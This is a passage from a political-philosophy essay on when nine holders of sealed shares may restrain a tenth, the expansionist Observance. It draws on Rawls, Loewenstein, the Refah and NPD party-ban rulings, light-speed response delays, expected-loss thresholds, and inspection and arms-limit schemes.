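Even if the same rules bound all ten holders, the nine would sometimes have to judge whether a holder was about to attack. Suppose they learn that the Observance has begun building a fleet. They may punish a holder that only wanted to defend itself if they act at once, or lose the chance to stop a war if they wait. Governments face a similar choice over sects and political parties, and philosophers and courts have proposed tests that differ widely in how much proof they require and how early they permit action. All of these tests concern groups inside one state, so applying them to sealed shares extends them.

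### Evidence that everyone could check

In section 34 of *A Theory of Justice*, just before he turns to the intolerant sect, Rawls argues that a government may limit liberty of conscience only when it reasonably expects damage to public order if it does nothing. That expectation must rest on evidence and reasoning that everyone can accept, which means ordinary observation and uncontroversial science. The damage must also be reasonably certain or close at hand, so a mere possibility is never enough and even a probability sometimes isn't.

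Thomas Aquinas's case for executing heretics fails this test. He argued that rulers execute counterfeiters, and that corrupting the faith, which gives life to the soul, is far worse than corrupting the coinage. Rawls replies that nobody can establish by generally accepted reasoning that faith gives life to the soul.

The same rule would exclude some arguments on both sides. A church among the nine could not cite a prophecy that the Observance will attack, and the Observance could not justify an invasion by saying that its neighbours are losing their souls. A count of warships would qualify because, even if the Observance disputed the total, its own engineers count ships in the same way.

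If the seal were complete, the nine would have only the Observance's doctrine as evidence. Rawls doesn't accept doctrine alone as proof of danger, so they could not justify acting until the fleet came out. The seal would also harm the Observance if it were innocent, because it could not show anyone that its shipyards were empty.

### Only in a constitutional crisis

*The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (Rawls, 1981) proposes a much stricter test for political speech. Rawls develops it from American cases about subversive advocacy, which means urging revolution or the unlawful use of force. In 1919 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes introduced the "clear and present danger" rule, which Marcuse later attacked for allowing intervention too late. Rawls objects that the rule allows it too readily, because judges must ask how dangerous a speech is, and people easily find political speech dangerous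 when they disagree with it. Holmes himself upheld a ten-year prison sentence for Eugene Debs, a Socialist who had run for president four times, for a speech against the First World War.

In 1927 Justice Louis Brandeis argued that the state may restrict speech only when the evil feared is so close that there is no time to avert it by discussion. The Supreme Court went further in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), ruling that a state may punish someone for advocating force only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

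Rawls approves of that ruling but would let a government restrict the content of political speech only in a constitutional crisis, when free institutions can't work or take the steps needed to preserve themselves. Neither a war nor a threat to destroy the state is enough. He points out that the United States held elections during its civil war, and he thinks it has never had such a crisis. Like Locke, he also thinks people rebel only after suffering serious injustice for a long time, so a call for revolution gives the government a warning and a chance to put things right.

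Medina finds this condition both vague and too demanding. A constitutional crisis could be a deadlock between branches of government or a dispute over what kind of government to have. Until the crisis arrives, people who want to destroy democracy may use every democratic freedom, and Medina thinks that waiting could be suicidal. The Weimar Republic's collapse supports this objection. By the time German institutions had stopped working, Hitler was chancellor, and his own government would have had to recognise the crisis.

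However, Rawls's condition protects only speech, so a state that accepted it could still disband a private army. Germany banned the Nazi storm troopers in April 1932, though a new government lifted the ban in June. The nine could likewise let the Observance preach whatever it liked and still limit its warships.

Rawls's optimism about rebels doesn't apply to the Observance. Better treatment from the nine wouldn't remove its reason for attacking, because it wants to rule them whether or not they have wronged it. Rawls also allows that a stable democracy might face a real crisis if outsiders overwhelmed it, and the Observance would be an outsider after the division.

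### Militant democracy

Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who had emigrated to the United States, thought democracies should act much earlier. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, Loewenstein (1937) describes fascism as a technique for gaining power, with hardly any programme. Fascists used free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament to make parliament unworkable, while taking care to stay within the law. Democracies believed they could not deny these freedoms to anyone without betraying their own principles. Loewenstein calls this legalistic blindness and concludes that "democracy must become militant".

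The article's second part, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937), reviews what European democracies had done. Loewenstein reports that countries that delayed legislation found it harder to suppress movements that had taken root. He thinks they should have acted soon after the Nazis took power in Germany.

Loewenstein's best example is Finland. In 1930 it banned parties that aimed to change the political order by force. The law was a response to the Communists, and a violent nationalist movement called the Lapuans had pressed for it. When the Lapuans rebelled, the government used the same laws against them, and their rising collapsed in March 1932. Finland later banned private armies and political uniforms. A fascist party could still take part in elections, but Loewenstein says that without its military trappings it became an ordinary party of little importance.

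His other examples are less reassuring. In 1933 the Austrian chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, banned the Nazis and the Communists. Nine months later he crushed the Socialists, who were loyal to the constitution, and set up a one-party state. Loewenstein condemns this, but he counts Estonia as a success although its president had almost unlimited powers under a one-party system. He expected Estonia to restore democracy soon, but its ban on parties lasted until the Soviet Union took over the country in 1940.

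Czechoslovakia had the most thorough laws against domestic extremists, and Loewenstein praised them for keeping the peace. The main party of its German minority obeyed them scrupulously. In the autumn of 1938, about seventeen months after his account ends, Nazi Germany annexed the region where most of that minority lived. The laws could not stop a powerful neighbour, and the Observance would be a neighbour after the division.

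According to *Democratising militant democracy?*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, Loewenstein offered pragmatic responses to fascism without a systematic moral justification for them. His advice therefore has no clear limit. He tells governments to act early but gives no rule for distinguishing Finland's use of emergency powers from Austria's.

### What two courts required

European judges have since tried to set such a limit. Refah Partisi (the Welfare Party), an Islamist party, won about 22% of the vote in Turkey's 1995 general election and then led a coalition government. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it in early 1998. The party challenged this at the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against it in 2003.

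The European Court of Human Rights asked whether there was plausible evidence that the risk to democracy was sufficiently imminent, whether the words and acts of Refah's leaders could be attributed to the whole party, and whether these gave a clear picture of an undemocratic society that the party wanted to create. The judges noted that Refah won about 35% of the vote in local elections in 1996, and that a poll in January 1997 projected 38% for it in an immediate general election and 67% in one four years later. They acknowledged that such polls can be uncertain, but concluded that Refah had a real chance of governing alone. The court held that a state need not wait until a party has seized power and begun to carry out its plans, and that Turkey had not been wrong to wait until the danger was real.

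Refah's constitution and coalition programme proposed nothing undemocratic. The judges relied instead on speeches by its leaders, because parties have hidden their aims until they took office. That is realistic, but it means a party can't clear itself by publishing a harmless programme. ICNL's *Refah Partisi (the Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* reports that three of the seven judges in the first chamber thought the ban disproportionate, though none of the seventeen who heard the appeal dissented.

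It is also hard to tell whether the ban worked. Former Refah politicians, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, founded a new party that disowned the Islamist label, and it won about two thirds of parliamentary seats in November 2002. The ban may have made them more moderate, or only more careful about what they said.

The court upheld the ban partly because Refah's leader had proposed that each religious community live under its own laws. The judges held that this would stop the state from guaranteeing individual rights, which people can't sign away, and would make people's rights depend on their religion. Sealed shares would likewise end that guarantee and make people's rights depend on where they live. The nine could reply that they are not a state and never had authority over the Observance's members. That reply is weaker if apostates ask for protection on the day of the division and the nine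 agree to a seal that denies it.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced a much weaker party in 2017, the NPD (later Die Heimat), and refused to ban it because there were no weighty signs that it could succeed. The court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) require only that success be possible, not probable. The judges said that waiting until success was probable would defeat the purpose of a provision that Germans wrote after the rise of the Nazis. But they dropped the rule the court had used to ban the Communist Party in 1956, which allowed a ban even if a party had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future.

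To judge a party's chances of achieving its aims, the Federal Constitutional Court looks at its membership, money, organisation, election results, allies and methods. Violence is strong evidence by itself, and so is creating an atmosphere of fear in one region. The NPD was working systematically against the free democratic order, which a ban also requires. But the court did not ban it, explaining in its press release, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), that the party had fewer than 6,000 members, no hope of a majority and no willing coalition partners. The court's 2024 funding judgment kept the rule that a party can be banned only if it has some chance of success.

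The Federal Constitutional Court argued that its test was no easier to meet than the European one. It noted that the European judges had upheld bans on small Basque parties that condoned terrorism, without asking how strong the parties were. Even so, a party forecast to win 67% of the vote posed a much nearer danger than one whose success is merely possible, and the German test would allow a ban of either.

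The table applies these tests to the Observance, first when it only preaches and then when it has begun to arm.

| Test | It preaches that everyone must obey its law, but has no fleet | It is building a fleet, but is still weaker than its neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls: evidence acceptable to all | Leave it alone | Act only if others can see the shipyards and the danger is near |
| Rawls: constitutional crisis | Let it preach | Let it preach (the test doesn't protect the fleet) |
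| Loewenstein: militant democracy | Act before the movement takes root | Act at once |
| European Court of Human Rights | Leave it alone | Act once it has a real and fairly near chance of success |
| Federal Constitutional Court | Leave it alone | Act if success is possible |

### Waiting across light years

Courts can wait for evidence because police can enforce a judgment within days. But suppose the Observance has one close neighbour and the other eight groups live 40 light years away. News of the Observance's shipyards takes 40 years to reach them, and their help, travelling at almost the speed of light, takes another 40 to arrive. Suppose also that the Observance's forces grow by 2% a year relative to its neighbour's, and that it needs three times the neighbour's strength to win.

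If the two start out equal, the Observance reaches three to one in about 55 years. Allies who sent help as soon as they saw equal forces would therefore be too late. Their help would arrive 80 years after the moment they saw, when the ratio was 1.02^80, or about 4.9, and the neighbour could have fallen 25 years earlier. To arrive just as the ratio reaches 3, they must leave when they see a ratio of 3 / 4.9, or about 0.62. They would have to act while the Observance still looked much weaker than its neighbour. (By then it would really be about 1.4 times as strong, because their picture would be 40 years old.)

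The ratio at which the allies must act depends heavily on the distance and on the rate of growth.

| Distance of the allies | Growth of 1% a year | Growth of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 40 light years | 1.4 | 0.62 |
| 100 light years | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Brandeis required a danger to be imminent because discussion could deal with a distant one. A war 80 years away is not imminent in the ordinary sense, but over 40 light years a question and its answer take 80 years, so the war could start before the Observance's reply to the first complaint arrived. One could keep Brandeis's purpose by calling a danger imminent when it will arrive before any remedy can.

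That reading would make almost every holder an imminent danger. Two neighbours with equal forces have a ratio of 1, which is above 0.62. The allies would therefore have to look at growth as well as strength, and that takes time, since a force growing at 2% a year needs 35 years to double. They would also have to assume the growth would continue for the 80 years after their picture, whereas the judges in the Refah case were cautious about a four-year forecast.

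How much evidence the allies need depends on what they plan to do. Suppose the neighbour keeps 2 of its 10 units in defence, so that the Observance needs 6 to overrun it. If the allies send the neighbour another 1.4 units, it will have 3.4, and the Observance could not overrun it even with all 10 of its own units. If the allies try to destroy the Observance's 6 units instead, they need 18. Reinforcing the neighbour takes far fewer units and does little harm to a peaceful Observance, although its rulers might see the new troops as preparation for an invasion. The allies could reasonably send reinforcements in response to a worrying trend, but they should have much better evidence before they attack.

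This option is unavailable if attackers can win with half the defender's strength. A neighbour would then need more than 20 units to be safe from the Observance's 10. The nine have 90 units between them, so they could not protect all nine shares at once with garrisons. They would have to disarm the Observance early or live with the risk.

### What a mistake would cost

One way to decide how much evidence is enough is to compare the losses from the two mistakes. Suppose the nine are deciding whether to allot the Observance its 10 units. If they refuse when the Observance would have kept the peace, its members lose 10 units needlessly. If they allot the share and the Observance conquers everyone, the nine lose 90.

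| | The Observance would have kept the peace | The Observance would have attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the share | 10 lost | 0 lost |
| Allot the share | 0 lost | 90 lost |

Let *p* be the chance that the Observance would attack. Refusing loses 10(1 − *p*) on average and allotting loses 90*p*, so refusing is better when *p* is above 10%. If a mutual defence agreement would limit the damage from an attack to 10 units, allotting loses only 10*p*, and refusing is better only when *p* is above 50%. Anyone who wants the Observance to have a share therefore has a strong reason to strengthen the nine's defences, because good defences reduce the harm from misjudging its intentions.

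The 10 units in the table are the Observance's loss. If the nine counted only their own losses, they would see a wrongful refusal as a gain, because they would receive the Observance's units. They would then refuse however small the risk, which is a good reason for somebody else to do the calculation.

The answer also depends on how far ahead one looks. With the 0.1% chance of attack per century assumed earlier for a sealed Observance, the total chance passes 10% after about 10,500 years and 50% after about 69,000. Someone who plans for millions of years would conclude that the nine should refuse, even with mutual defence. But an attack after 69,000 years does less harm than one next year, because the nine will have enjoyed their shares until then. The table doesn't account for this difference.

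Rawls would object to the whole method. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of American Communist leaders using Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which courts decide whether the gravity of an evil, discounted by its improbability, justifies restricting speech. The 10% threshold comes from the same kind of reasoning. Rawls compares the formula to a maxim of decision theory for people who want to maximize the sum of social advantages, and in his theory no such sum can justify limiting a basic liberty. He accepts that this can look irrational, and that insisting the danger be imminent can sometimes even look suicidal.

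He has a practical point as well as a principled one. If the loss from an attack rises from 90 units to 9,990, the threshold falls from 10% to 0.1%. People planning for whole galaxies can nearly always describe a disaster large enough to justify suppressing a group they fear.

Rawls allows a basic liberty to be restricted to prevent a greater loss of basic liberties, but only if there is no other way to prevent that loss. If the Observance forced its law on the nine, they would lose their freedom of conscience, which is a basic liberty. In the calculation above, mutual defence raises the threshold from 10% to 50%. For Rawls, if mutual defence works, it rules out the restriction altogether.

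A defender of the calculation could answer that star systems are not on Rawls's list of basic liberties. That seems right. Rawls's rule would protect the Observance's worship and preaching wherever its members lived, but it would not by itself entitle them to 10 units.

### Terms fixed in advance

The ten groups could reduce their need for such judgements by agreeing on terms before anyone settles. They might limit each holder's size or weapons, inspect one another, promise mutual defence, or sign agreements that nobody can break.

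**Size limits.** A limit on territory would stop any holder from becoming too strong to dislodge, whether it grew by conquest, purchase or conversion. The delay calculation could be used to set a limit on weapons. If every holder keeps 1 unit in defence and nobody may have more than 0.6 units of ships that can reach another share, allies 40 light years away can still respond in time to a holder that exceeds the limit and grows by 2% a year.

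But a holder that cheated could grow much faster. At 10% a year, it would go from 0.6 units to 3 in about 17 years, long before help could arrive. Only a defence already in place would stop it. With the three-to-one ratio, each holder would need about 3.4 units to be safe from a neighbour that used all 10 of its own, so every group would spend about a third of its resources on safety. The limit also assumes that people can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, which is hard for lasers.

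**Inspection.** Limits are of little use if nobody can check them. But a share is no longer sealed if outside inspectors can visit its shipyards, so the groups would have to write that exception into the seal from the start. Visits every ten years would catch a force growing by 2% a year before it had grown by more than about 22%. Inspection would give distant allies better evidence, but the report would still take 40 years to reach them.

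Inspectors who came to count ships might also see a prison, or meet an apostate who asked to leave with them. The Observance's rulers would expect this and might refuse inspection even if they had no fleet. The nine could offer to use machines that report only on weapons. They would lose a chance to learn about the apostates, but a refusal would then be stronger evidence of hidden weapons.

The promise of mutual defence would have to cover the Observance too. Otherwise it would be an alliance of nine against one, and the Observance would have good reason to arm. But if the free republic sent a fleet to liberate the apostates, the other holders would have to help the Observance keep them. Some of the nine might refuse, and the Observance's rulers could easily foresee this. They might then build a larger fleet than they needed for peace, which would alarm the nine.

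**Binding agreements.** The unbreakable contracts that Moorhouse and MacAskill hope for could cover weapons as well as trade. If the Observance's machines would not carry out an invasion even on its rulers' orders, the nine would not need to know what the rulers wanted. They would only need to check once that the restriction was in place, and perhaps again whenever the Observance built new machines.

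Someone must write the contract before anyone knows what it will have to cover. If it defined aggression too narrowly, a holder could find a harmful act that it didn't mention. If it defined aggression too broadly, it could stop a holder from defending itself or sheltering a refugee. A contract that nobody can break also can't be corrected, so a drafting mistake could bind the groups for millions of years. They could allow amendments that all ten agree to, but then any holder that gained from a mistake could block the correction.

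### Equal terms and special terms

The nine might prefer to impose these terms only on the Observance, since the others have shown no wish to rule anybody. Loewenstein's survey gives a reason not to. Most countries worded their bans generally, even when everyone knew which party they had in mind. In 1936 the Swiss government proposed outlawing the Communists by name, but public opinion was so hostile that parliament changed the bill into a ban on all subversive movements. General wording proved useful in Finland, where laws aimed at the Communists turned out to apply to the Lapuans too. A limit on everyone's fleets would likewise apply to the free republic, which the nine might not have thought to fear.

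A term that binds all ten holders doesn't require anyone to decide which doctrines are dangerous. Each group restrains itself in return for the same restraint from the others, and the Observance can't say that the other nine have singled it out. Binding only the Observance would require a finding that it is more dangerous than the rest, based on evidence and made by a judge who doesn't stand to gain. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the NPD's resemblance to the Nazis was evidence of its aims but could not by itself justify a ban. By the same reasoning, the Observance's creed might justify watching it closely, but not special limits. If a holder's fleet exceeded a limit that applied to everyone, however, the others could demand more frequent inspections, whatever that holder believed.

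A rule worded the same for everyone can still burden some groups more than others. Rawls thinks election campaign laws may regulate political speech if they favour no doctrine, burden all groups equitably, and restrict no more than they need to. An example of an unequal burden is closing certain public places to speakers, which may look neutral but mainly hurts poorer groups that can't afford other ways to be heard. A duty to admit inspectors could similarly burden people who believe that a stranger's presence defiles holy ground. Rawls's last condition suggests that if sensors in the shipyards would work nearly as well, the groups should not insist on inspectors.

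A rule that every holder must let its members leave would also be worded to apply to all ten. But nine already comply, so it would target the Observance as plainly as the Swiss bill targeted the Communists. The nine could defend the rule by pointing to the apostates, but they would be wrong to call it a precaution against attack.
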